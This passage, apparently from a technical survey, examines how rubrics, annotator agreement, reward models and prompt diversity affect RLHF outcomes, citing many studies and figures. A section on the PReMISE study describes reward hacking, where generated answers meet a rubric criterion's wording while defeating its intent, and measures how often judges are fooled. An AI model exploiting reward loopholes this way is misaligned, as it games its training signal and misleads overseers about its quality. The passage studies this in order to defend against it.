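Criteria can still conflict under all of these methods, but the developer chooses how to weight them, instead of leaving the decision to annotators, who would have made it silently and perhaps differently each time. The methods also changed both the labelling task and how the model was trained, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit came from more specific instructions.

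### From clearer criteria to higher agreement

The argument for specific rubrics is that clearer criteria should make annotators agree more often, which should reduce noise in the labels. Less noisy labels should then produce a better reward model, which should produce a better policy.

The best evidence from human annotators for the link between criteria and agreement comes from a study of hate speech labelling. Röttger and colleagues divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts.

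| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Telling annotators to apply a standard made no difference to their agreement until the guidelines spelled the standard out. Judging by the kappas, the two loosely instructed groups would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance alone. The detailed guidelines were both longer and more specific than the definition, so the experiment doesn't strictly separate the effects of length and specificity, but it seems unlikely that extra length alone increased agreement.

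Experiments that change only the instructions given to people are much harder to find for preference pairs, even in work from 2025 and 2026. In one of the few, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between short stretches of play in a driving game. The car lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. People could judge the stretches by the points collected or by the quality of the decisions. A stretch in which the car picks up a coin while driving away from its goal may earn more points than the alternative despite worse decisions.

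Changing only the question moved people's choices towards the intended standard, but the effect was statistically significant only for some standards and settings. People followed the standard much more closely after training, or when the researchers showed them the relevant calculations. This suggests that people who annotate language model outputs may need help applying a criterion, such as a reference for drug doses, as well as the criterion itself.

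Other evidence on human agreement lacks a proper comparison. *Consultation Checklists* (2022) reports much higher agreement among evaluators who used checklists to assess automatically generated medical notes than an earlier study had found without them, but the two studies used different data and different numbers of annotators.

In *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,331 preference pairs on Chinese legal tasks, the process had four steps:

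1. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each task from a reference answer, the task's requirements and background law.
2. A fixed rule or a language model scored the candidate answers against the rubric.
3. The researchers formed pairs in which the better answer ranked in the top half and scored at least 10% higher than the worse one.
4. An annotator checked each pair against the rubric, and the researchers kept only those on which the annotator and the automatic scores agreed.

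In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with one another 79% of the time, or 84% with ties left out. Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence that rubric-guided annotation works, but nobody labelled the same pairs without a rubric. The last two steps had also already removed close calls and disputed cases, which would raise agreement under any instructions. The check covered fewer than 70 pairs. Agreement was 96% on writing tasks and only 65% on legal analysis, but each figure is based on just a few pairs.

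Model judges also agree with each other more when the criteria are narrow. *CheckEval* (2025) breaks general criteria into yes-or-no questions, which raised average agreement among 12 models by 0.45.

Rewording instructions can change ratings even when the meaning stays the same. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of the same instructions, such as asking whether a response is "understandable" or "clear and easy to comprehend". Ten freelance annotators rated 650 items under varying versions, and their agreement stayed fairly high, with a kappa of 0.80. Model judges had a kappa of 0.89 with fixed wording, but across versions it fell to an average that the paper gives as 0.24 in one place and 0.40 in another. Their agreement across versions was higher when the task had concrete criteria, such as whether an answer matches a reference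 (0.47) or follows from the evidence supplied (0.69), than when they judged open-ended quality (0.28). Specific criteria may therefore make ratings less sensitive to phrasing.

Labels can also depart from a standard when all its criteria favour the same answer. Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to Anthropic's harmlessness data, using GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favoured. When the principles agreed, the human label went against them 28.9% of the time, compared with 14.4% in a second safety dataset. Reward models fine-tuned on Anthropic's labels went against the consensus in about 22% of cases.

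These annotators had never seen the 21 principles, so they weren't disobeying them, and GPT-4o will have misjudged some pairs. Still, the figures show how far a published list of principles can be from the standard annotators apply. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) draws the same conclusion from this work.

### From higher agreement to fewer errors

If two annotators are each right with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

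q² + (1 − q)²

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators then corresponds to a q of about 84%. If a better rubric raised agreement to 90%, q would be about 95%, and the share of wrong labels would fall from 16% to 5%. But the equation has a second solution, in which annotators agree 90% of the time but are right only 5% of the time, as they were under the coverage rubric.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly. They selected 1,147 difficult preference pairs from existing datasets. In many of them, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. Experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no questions for each prompt, working from the prompt alone so that the answers could not influence the criteria. Two annotators drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer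 merged the drafts and removed anything subjective or inessential.

For a controlled study, the researchers drew 100 of these pairs at random. Two experienced annotators and Google's Gemini model labelled them under both the human-written rubrics and rubrics that Gemini had generated for the same prompts. The table gives the share of labels that matched the benchmark's preferred answer.

| Who labelled the pairs | Human-written rubrics | Gemini-written rubrics | Fall |
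|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% | 31 points |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% | 29 points |

Changing the rubric lowered accuracy by about 30 points, while replacing the people with Gemini lowered it by only 7 to 9. Gemini with a good rubric was far more accurate than people with a poor one. A score of 54% on 100 pairs is indistinguishable from chance.

Some of the model-written rubrics in *RubricBench* are specific but wrong. One user wrote only "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written rubric favors an answer that points out that the interest rate is missing and asks for it. The model-written rubric checks only whether the arithmetic is correct, so an answer that invents a rate of 3% and calculates from it wins. Another user asked for code to convert every possible SQL database query into another format. The human-written rubric favors an answer that admits this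 is unrealistic and handles a stated subset. The model-written one requires particular software libraries the user never mentioned.

Three of the five methods that the researchers tested for generating rubrics with models produced 13 to 15 items per prompt, about three times as many as a typical human rubric, but recovered only 40% to 54% of the human criteria. Around 70% of the items from these three methods matched no human criterion. Model-written items were also more often unnecessary (18% against 10%) and more often extremely rigid (13% against 8%) than human-written ones. Increasing the number of human-written items from two to eight, however, raised the accuracy of one Gemini model from 75.4% to 85.3%.

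The human part of the study is small, and the researchers chose pairs that tend to mislead, so a poor rubric would probably do less damage on ordinary data. Nobody in the study worked without a rubric, but the full benchmark tested model judges that way. Gemini 3 Flash was right 56.4% of the time with no rubric, 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with the human-written one, so on average its own rubrics helped slightly rather than doing harm. The medical example predicts that poor criteria make careful people choose the wrong answer and agree with one another in doing so. The study confirms only the first part, because it did not measure agreement.

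Even good criteria did not settle every comparison. Some judges found that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway because they preferred its explanation. In one pair, both answers met every item, and the judge made up another criterion to separate them. These are the cases of conflict and indifference described above. An explicit order of priority would help with conflict but not with indifference.

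Model-written rubrics can also fail by being too general. On *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, when model judges wrote a rubric before judging, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points for four judges and fell from 80.7% to 71.8% for a fifth, Kimi K2.5. Huang and colleagues suspect that these rubrics emphasised broad qualities such as clarity and completeness but missed the legal issues.

Reading a rubric may not be enough to catch such problems. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) manually reviewed model-written checklist items that had reduced agreement with human evaluations, and over 85% of them looked usable. A more reliable test is to label a small set of pairs using the rubric and compare the labels with expert decisions.

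### From fewer errors to a better reward model

When errors are random, a rough rule from learning theory is that the number of labels needed grows as 1/(2q − 1)², where q is the fraction of labels that are right. By this rule, a label that is right 84% of the time is worth 0.45 of a perfect one, and a label that is right 95% of the time is worth 0.80. A rubric that raised accuracy from 84% to 95% would therefore make each label worth about 1.8 of the old ones. If the gain from preference data rises 4 points with each tenfold increase in data, the rubric would add about 1 point at every dataset size. The slope would stay the same, which fits what Aouad and colleagues found for random noise.

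Cost can cancel this advantage. If checking each dose against a reference doubles the time per label, the same budget buys half as many labels, each worth 1.8 of the old ones, which leaves the developer slightly worse off. Where errors really are random and labels are cheap, Anthropic's choice to rely on a large number of labels looks reasonable.

Collecting more data doesn't correct systematic errors, such as a shared preference for long answers. A rubric that corrects them could raise the maximum gain, and its benefit would grow with the dataset. A rubric like the coverage one would lower that maximum. Neither *RubricBench* nor the hate speech experiment can test this prediction, because neither involved training reward models.

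There is some direct evidence that giving annotators guidance improves reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human labels added 0.4 points to a reward model's score when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 1.1 points when they also had guidelines and a description of the task. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines.

### From a better reward model to a better policy

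Huang and colleagues had ten model judges and reward models each pick the best of four answers to legal questions. Ranking the ten by accuracy on *LEGALREWARDBENCH* gave almost the same order as ranking them by the quality of the answers they picked, with a correlation of 0.98. The differences in quality were small, however. Answers averaged 51.0 points without selection and 54.3 with the best judge. The result doesn't show what happens when a policy trains on the labels.

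In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies on answers labelled by either a specialised reward model, which scored 94.3 on the first version of RewardBench, or a general language model, which scored 84.0. The policy trained on the general model's labels did better by 1.4 points on average, despite that model's lower RewardBench score.

The same researchers also tested how instructions affect the trained policy. This experiment is the most direct challenge to specific rubrics because it covers every step from the instructions to the policy. A language model with 70 billion parameters labelled four answers to each prompt under different instructions, and the researchers used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on the same number of pairs from each version. Adding coarse guidelines to a plain comparison changed the average benchmark score from 41.47 to 41.30. With an explanation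 required in both cases, replacing coarse guidelines with fine-grained ones for each type of task lowered the score by 0.9 points.

| Benchmark | Coarse guidelines | Fine-grained guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 6.60 |
| WildBench | 25.90 | 24.56 |
| ArenaHard | 31.9 | 29.6 |
| Eurus | 57.64 | 57.68 |
| LiveBench | 22.9 | 23.8 |
| Average, with MT-Bench multiplied by ten | 41.23 | 40.33 |

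He and colleagues conclude that detailed checklists restrict what the labelling model considers and that simple instructions work better. But with detailed checklists, scores fell only on MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard, where a model judge rates open-ended answers. Scores stayed level or rose slightly on Eurus and LiveBench, which mostly test mathematics, coding and reasoning with checkable answers. The judges behind the first three benchmarks may prefer the same kinds of answers as a labelling model that has no detailed guidelines.

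The guidelines themselves are another possible cause, because language models wrote them. If they had the faults that Zhang and colleagues found in model-written rubrics, the experiment shows the harm done by wrong criteria rather than by specific ones. The experiment also used a model as the annotator and tested only one amount of training data. Its largest effect came from having the labelling model score each answer separately, without guidelines, which raised the average to 43.45, about 2 points above the plain comparison.

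## Rubrics written for each prompt and applied by a model

A rubric for human annotators usually has to cover thousands of prompts, because writing and learning new criteria for each one would take too long. Language models make it practical to use a separate rubric for every prompt. One model writes the criteria, another marks answers against them, and training uses the marks directly as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which gave the method its name, presents it as a middle way between checking answers against a key and learning a reward from preference rankings.

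### From criteria to a reward

The process has four steps:

1. A language model reads the prompt and writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight for its importance.
2. The policy writes several answers to the prompt.
3. A model judge marks every answer on every criterion, giving 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The reward for an answer is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

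In the earlier example about taking paracetamol and ibuprofen together, the short answer was correct and the long one gave a dangerous daily limit. A rubric for that prompt might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that most adults can take both drugs | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives no dose above the safe limit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lists the main side effects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
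| Explains how each drug works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 6/8 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

The training algorithm, often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt and lowers the probability of the others. If every answer meets the same criteria, the scores are equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious failure with minor successes. Suppose the developer adds two more criteria of weight 1 that only the long answer meets, such as advice on alcohol and on when to see a doctor. Each addition is reasonable, but together they make the long answer win by 0.70 to 0.60. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the dose more weight or cap the score of any answer that gets it wrong.

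The best variant in *Rubrics as Rewards* scored up to 28% higher on a version of HealthBench, in relative terms, than simpler methods in which a judge gives an overall rating. HealthBench is a set of medical questions whose answers are graded with expert-written rubrics, so it probably favours policies trained on rubrics.

### What preference labels still do

With this method, nobody has to label the policy's answers pair by pair. But a model can write bad criteria, so developers still use preference labels to check them. They may keep only the rubrics that reproduce known labels, train a model to write such rubrics, or test the finished judge on held-out labelled pairs.

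In *OpenRubrics* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues give a language model a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one, and ask it for criteria that explain the choice, a step called contrastive rubric generation. Some criteria are hard rules that restate explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit, and others are principles, such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair using the rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict contradicts the label. They use the remaining rubrics to fine-tune one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge answers with them.

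In the February 2026 version, the 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.1% over ten test scores, 8.4 points more than the best earlier judge of similar size. The same base model scored 57.7% when it wrote rubrics and judged without this fine-tuning. The gains were largest where prompts contain explicit instructions that can be checked, with a gain of 19.8 points on one such test. On HelpSteer3, which records human preferences, the gain was only 1.8 points.

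The filter checks whether a rubric agrees with the label, but not whether the label is right. If an annotator chose an answer for its length, a criterion that rewards more detail will pass. *CDRRM* (2026) uses the same kind of filter and has the same weakness. In *OpenRubrics*, existing reward models rather than people chose the better answer for the science and medical prompts.

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses preference labels more directly, to train the rubric writer by reinforcement learning. The writer receives a higher reward when the weighted criteria favour the answer that people preferred.

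### Why a random rubric adds almost nothing

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured how much the quality of a rubric matters. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges, one from Tulu3 and one from Qwen3, and tested them on pairs of answers in which the worse one has the more attractive style. For each pair, the judge's own base model wrote five rubrics. GPT-5 scored these from 1 to 5 on how well they captured the prompt's intent and separated the two answers. The researchers counted rubrics scoring 4 or 5 as good and those scoring 1 or 2 as poor, and used 300 pairs with at least one of each.

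| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy of the Tulu3 judge | Accuracy of the Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

With 300 pairs, the effect of a random rubric is too small to distinguish from zero. Rubrics clearly affected the judges, since good and poor ones changed accuracy by 8 to 14 points. The effect of a random rubric is small partly because the gains from good rubrics and the losses from poor ones cancel out. For the Tulu3 judge, a mixture of 57% good rubrics and 43% poor ones would leave accuracy unchanged.

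Cancellation can't be the full explanation, though, because most individual rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in either direction. This is probably because the rubrics came from the same base model as the judge, so they contained few considerations that the judge would have missed. A criterion that both answers meet also doesn't help the judge choose between them. Rubrics from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, raised the Tulu3 judge's average on four benchmarks from 55.0% to 70.4%, while the judge's own rubrics lowered it to 52.8%.

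GPT-5 had access to the preference labels when it scored the rubrics. The table therefore shows what a developer could gain by using those labels to pick rubrics, which is impossible for a new prompt that has no label.

To get around this, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled 16 rubrics for each labelled pair and recorded which ones moved the judge towards the label. They trained the rubric writer to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge to recognise misleading ones and decide without them. The Tulu3 judge's average rose to 58.3%. A policy trained on its verdicts had a length-corrected win rate of 25.0% on AlpacaEval, against 19.0% with an ordinary judge trained on the same 5,000 pairs. A stronger rubric writer would have helped the weaker judge far more than this method did.

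### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimisation comes mainly from the reward model's mistakes in ranking the best answers. They build on the earlier result that training with a KL penalty of weight β reweights answers by e^(r/β), where r is the reward. Suppose that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the reward model's scores are spread the same way but may put the answers in the wrong order. With β at 0.1, training raises the probability of an answer that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0.5, by a factor of 148. The trained policy then draws 63% of its answers from the top tenth by score and less than 1% from the bottom half.

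If every score is right, this policy beats the starting one 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the worse half of the answers lowers the win rate by only 0.2 points, while reversing the order of the better half lowers it to 60%. The KL divergence is 1.3 in all three cases, because it depends on the spread of the scores and not on which answers receive them. As optimisation gets stronger, the policy concentrates on fewer of the top-scoring answers, so errors in scoring those answers can make true quality rise and then fall. In the researchers' calculations, a reward model that ranks the top 40% correctly does almost as well as a perfect one, even if it gets the rest wrong.

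The theory assumes that equally good answers get equal scores. Rewarding length breaks this assumption, because a mediocre answer can then reach the top of the ranking by being long. Comparing only excellent answers might never reveal this fault.

Excellent answers are rare in the policy's own output, so the researchers took them from stronger models. An ordinary reward model trained on these answers may learn to recognise the stronger model's style, but a rubric is less prone to this because it rewards only what its criteria describe. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from each prompt. The researchers scored a pool of strong answers with it, showed GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring ones, and asked it to add, rewrite, split or delete criteria so that the rubric would distinguish between them. They then repeated the process with the revised rubric.

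One prompt describes a girl with pain near the inner corner of her eye, chills and double vision. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a dangerous clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. The revised rubric also gave points for mentioning urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did, and for noting which other nerves the clot might affect. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

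To test the rubrics, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on 5,000 medical prompts. GPT-4.1 then compared the policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same base.

| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
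| Refined on four pairs from a strong model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |
| Ordinary reward model, trained on the policy's own answers | 26.8% | 0.304 |

Training with the unrefined rubric gave a lower win rate than training with the ordinary reward model, and also lower than the 25.8% from training the policy to imitate the strong model's answers. Rubrics beat both methods only after several rounds of refinement. Over long training, quality peaked early and then fell sharply with the initial rubric or one refined on a single pair, while with the most refined rubrics it declined much later.

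The evidence for the proposed mechanism is mixed. On pairs of good answers, the initial rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and refinement on four pairs raised this to 49.2%. (Ties counted as errors, so the figures can fall below 50%.) Refinement helped less on weaker answers. However, rubrics refined on varied answers were slightly less accurate on good pairs, at 47.9%, but still produced the better policy. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be noise, or variety may help in a way the theory leaves out.

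GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the effect of refinement, but it means the win rates cannot show where GPT-4.1's standard differs from people's. The HealthBench scores are a partial check, and they rise in nearly the same order as the win rates.

### Agreement does not make a rubric hard to exploit

Training rewards a policy for any answer that scores well, including answers that meet the wording of a criterion but defeat its purpose. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested for this weakness in reusable rubrics, which apply to many prompts and so spread any flaw widely. For each criterion, one language model wrote answers intended to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. A second model scored the answers out of 10, and a third, which did not see the scores, decided whether the high-scoring answers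 were exploits. The fool rate is the share of all attempts that scored at least 7 and were judged to be exploits.

The researchers compared rubrics from their own method with those from AgentEval, Inverse CAI, AutoRule, CritiQ and Auto-Rubric. They measured agreement among three model judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for more than two raters. They measured accuracy as the share of human or AI preference labels that the judges reproduced using the rubric.

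| Method | Average number of criteria | Agreement | Fool rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| *PReMISE*, before repair | 20.0 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI had almost the same agreement between judges but very different fool rates, and the rubrics with the lowest agreement were the hardest to exploit. Judges who read the same wording tend to accept the same loophole. If a criterion asks for a source for every dose, all three judges may agree that an answer with invented sources meets it. Precise wording can also help an attacker, and Roy and colleagues blame it for the high fool rate of their own unrepaired rubrics.

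One repair kept only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scored higher, which raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The original method had favoured criteria on which answers often differ, but answers can often differ in length without the longer one being better. The other repair rewrote criteria to include score caps, lists of what not to reward, and rules against offsetting one failure with another success. This cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed agreement (0.531 to 0.519). Accuracy stayed at about 65%, so a developer who tested the rubrics only on ordinary preference pairs would have seen no improvement.

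These fool rates are rough. Three people reviewed answers that the checking model had labelled as exploits, and a majority confirmed only 72.7% of them. The researchers also did not train a policy on the rubrics, so they did not measure how often one would find the loopholes by itself.

### Rubrics that learn from expert writing

Meta's research on academic writing shows that a rubric can reward the wrong qualities. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from a published paper, had a language model write a replacement of similar length, and asked model judges to compare the two. Without a rubric, the judges chose the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. With rubrics that a model wrote for each section, the replacement scored higher every time.

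The initial rubrics were long checklists of the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. Experts leave most of these out of an introduction because they appear elsewhere in the paper. The checklists therefore gave higher scores to introductions that tried to cover the whole paper than to ones like an expert's.

The remedy requires no new preference labels, because the researchers assume that the expert's section is better than the model's in each pair. A language model repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics to widen the gap between the two sections' scores "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". In a trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, the expert's average lead on held-out papers rose from −4.2 points to +2.76. The researchers limited the length of the instructions, so the model had to merge criteria instead of adding more. The learned rubrics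 reward sections that are selective, concise and limited to their purpose.

There is little evidence from human judges. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a report on Meta's September announcement, counts 38 human judgments. In 18 of them, the researchers rated sections of their own papers and preferred the trained model to its untrained version 16 times. In the other 20, readers of stories preferred the trained model 19 times. Neither test compared the trained model with expert writers. The much higher scores from model judges are based on Meta's own learned rubrics. Even on those rubrics, training raised the score for Wikipedia articles only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing scores 10.

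Meta's method also revises the rubrics during training. After each round, the researchers look for new differences between the experts' writing and the improved policy's, and they stop when they can't find any. Any rubric needs some revision, because a criterion that the policy always meets no longer separates its answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) moves weight towards the criteria that the policy fails most often and clarifies ambiguous wording between stages. It also limits the credit for a criterion according to how much of the requirement the answer covers and supports with evidence. *EvoRS* (2026) similarly adapts its reward system to the current policy's answers. Shifting weight towards failures is risky, since a policy may keep failing a criterion because the criterion is wrong.

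### Whether more criteria keep helping

The number of criteria in a rubric is a poor guide to how well it works. In the comparison by Roy and colleagues, AgentEval with 4 criteria and AutoRule with 26 had the same accuracy. The extra criteria that helped in *RubricBench* came from experts who had already removed the inessential ones. The extra criteria in *Chasing the Tail* helped because GPT-4.1 wrote them to break ties between strong answers. Meta's checklists had many criteria but ranked every pair in the wrong order.

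Checking answers against a rubric also takes a lot of computation. With 12 criteria and 16 answers to each of 5,000 prompts, a judge must give 960,000 marks in a single pass through the data. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a basic obstacle to training on rubrics, because open-ended tasks have so many relevant criteria that checking them all is impractical and checking only a few leaves the assessment incomplete.

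An extra criterion is worth adding if it separates answers that the rubric currently scores equally and ranks them correctly. By this standard, rubric quality becomes the limiting factor very early. In *C2*, it was already the limiting factor with the first rubric that a model wrote for itself, and in *Chasing the Tail*, a rubric written from the prompt alone performed worse than an ordinary reward model.

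None of these experiments varied the number of preference labels used to build the rubrics, so they show a larger gain at one dataset size but not how the gain changes with more labels. The effect of rubrics on the maximum gain depends on where their standard comes from. If developers select rubrics because they reproduce existing labels, the criteria will keep any bias the annotators shared. A standard from outside those labels, such as expert writing or a pharmacist's dose table, could remove that bias and raise the maximum.

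## Diversity of prompts

Annotators can apply even a good rubric only to the prompts in the dataset. If every prompt is a medical question, the reward model has no examples from which to learn what makes a good cover letter.

Developers use prompts to collect preference data and to run reinforcement learning, and prompt diversity has different effects at each stage. Only the prompts for preference data need labelled answers, and DPO uses only these prompts.

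### Measuring diversity

Prompt diversity is how much the prompts in a dataset differ from one another. The simplest measure is the number of unique prompts, but this counts paraphrases separately. For example, "Can I take paracetamol with ibuprofen?" and "Is it OK to combine ibuprofen and paracetamol?" count as two prompts, even though labelling both adds almost nothing over labelling one.

Topic coverage is the range of requests in the dataset and, ideally, how evenly the prompts are spread across that range. One way to combine the two is e^H, where H = −Σ s log s and s is each topic's share of the prompts. Ten equally common topics score 10. If one topic has 91% of the prompts and the other nine have 1% each, the score is 1.6. The score depends on how finely the developer divides the topics.

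Embedding distance can measure diversity without a list of topics. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The two paracetamol questions would lie close together, so the second would add little to the dataset's average distance. But gibberish lies far from everything else, so a high average doesn't prove that the prompts are useful.

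Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, propose a measure based on wording:

diversity = (share of two-word sequences that are distinct) × √(number of prompts)

They trained a small model on 24 subsets of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A linear fit of the resulting quality scores to this measure had less than a quarter of the error of a linear fit to the number of prompts. Much of the improvement may come from the square root, though, because quality rose more slowly as they added prompts. They don't report how well the square root alone fits the scores.

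They tried using the measure, with modest results. Starting from 6,000 prompts, they added 6,000 more that shared few word sequences with a sample of the existing ones. Compared with adding 6,000 at random, this raised the diversity score from 18.9 to 19.8 and the quality score by an average of 0.25 points across six training runs, though one of the six got worse.

### Four things that are not prompt diversity

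A dataset can vary in other ways that are easy to confuse with the variety of its prompts:

- The number of answers per prompt. Ten answers to one question about a rash provide more labels but no new kind of request.
- The contrast between the two answers in a pair, meaning how far apart they are in quality or wording.
- The difficulty of the prompts. A thousand geometry problems from olympiads are hard, but they are much alike.
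- The variety of the annotators, which affects whose judgments the labels record.

Contrast between the two answers in a pair causes the most confusion, because researchers have studied it under names such as "information" and "diversity". *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares preference datasets by their scale, tolerance of noise and "information content". It measures information content by the similarity between the embeddings of the two answers, and counts pairs with a similarity below 0.8 as highly informative. This doesn't measure the diversity of prompts, since a dataset could score well even if all its prompts were about cooking. Training on highly informative pairs often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

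In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked whether pairs should vary in how strongly one answer beats the other. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's data, measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair, and trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained policies with these reward models and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the preferred answers in the test data.

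| Policy | Win rate with all pairs | With the best random subset | With the best subset chosen by gap | Share of pairs kept in that subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The table overstates the results for both kinds of subset, because it gives only the best of several sizes. Even so, choosing pairs by gap clearly beat choosing them at random, most likely because it removed wrong labels. When GPT-4 relabelled a sample, its labels matched the originals less than half the time in the 20% of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the 20% with the largest. Beyond some point, stricter filtering made results worse, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the model learned too simple a standard from the remaining pairs.

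Their theoretical argument for large, consistent gaps is weaker. If the better answer would win with probability p, training on a single label treats p as 1. The resulting squared error in the training loss contains the factor Var(p) + (1 − average p)². That factor is 0.04 if p is 0.8 for every pair, and 0.05 if p is 0.7 for half of them and 0.9 for the rest. But the formula multiplies this factor by the average squared gap between the scores, which grows as p rises. If the reward model's scores are exactly right, the product is 0.026 when p is 0.6, 0.077 when it is 0.8 and 0.022 when it is 0.95, so choosing larger gaps can increase the error.

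A model can learn from answers that are no longer worth imitating if they are paired with worse ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further training on another model's answers made its open language model worse, but that training the model to prefer those same answers over even weaker ones improved it. The variety of models that write the answers also seems to matter. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that an existing mixture of preference pairs raised a small model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points, while datasets in which one fixed pair of models wrote all the answers raised it by an average of only 0.6 points.

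### Labelled prompts: more questions or more answers

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, directly compared adding new prompts with adding answers to old ones. They sampled up to 40 solutions to each of 11,000 mathematics questions. In one series of reward models, they used all the questions and raised the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and raised the number of questions from an eighth of the total to all 11,000. Both series therefore grow from 55,000 labelled solutions to the same 440,000.

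The researchers tested each reward model by best-of-N sampling on new mathematics problems, with N set to 4 or 64. At every dataset size below the maximum, training on more questions worked better than training on more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger with 64 answers to choose from. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly as they added questions. They varied the number of questions only eightfold, which is too narrow a range to show when that growth would slow.

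Several solutions to one question are partly redundant because they share its concepts and its typical mistakes. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and their formula gives a rough idea of the cost. If Q questions have m solutions each, and labels for the same question have a correlation of ρ, the data is worth about

Qm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

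independent labels. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it is only an analogy for training a reward model. With an invented ρ of 0.1, it gives these values:

| Questions | Solutions per question | Labelled solutions | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | 40 | 55,000 | 11,200 |
| 11,000 | 5 | 55,000 | 39,300 |
| 11,000 | 40 | 440,000 | 89,800 |

However many solutions a developer adds, the value never exceeds Q/ρ, which is 13,750 for the smaller set of questions. Adding new questions raises this limit. The idea is similar to the overlap parameter p in the law Aouad and colleagues proposed, where p represents how much comparisons from one prompt help with another.

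Collecting more than one answer or pair per prompt can still be better, because a new prompt also costs money. An annotator has to read it, and perhaps look up facts, before judging any answer. Under the same formula, the best number of answers per prompt is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ), where c is the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of one more answer. If a new prompt costs as much as four answers, the best number is 6 when ρ is 0.1 and 2 when ρ is 0.5.

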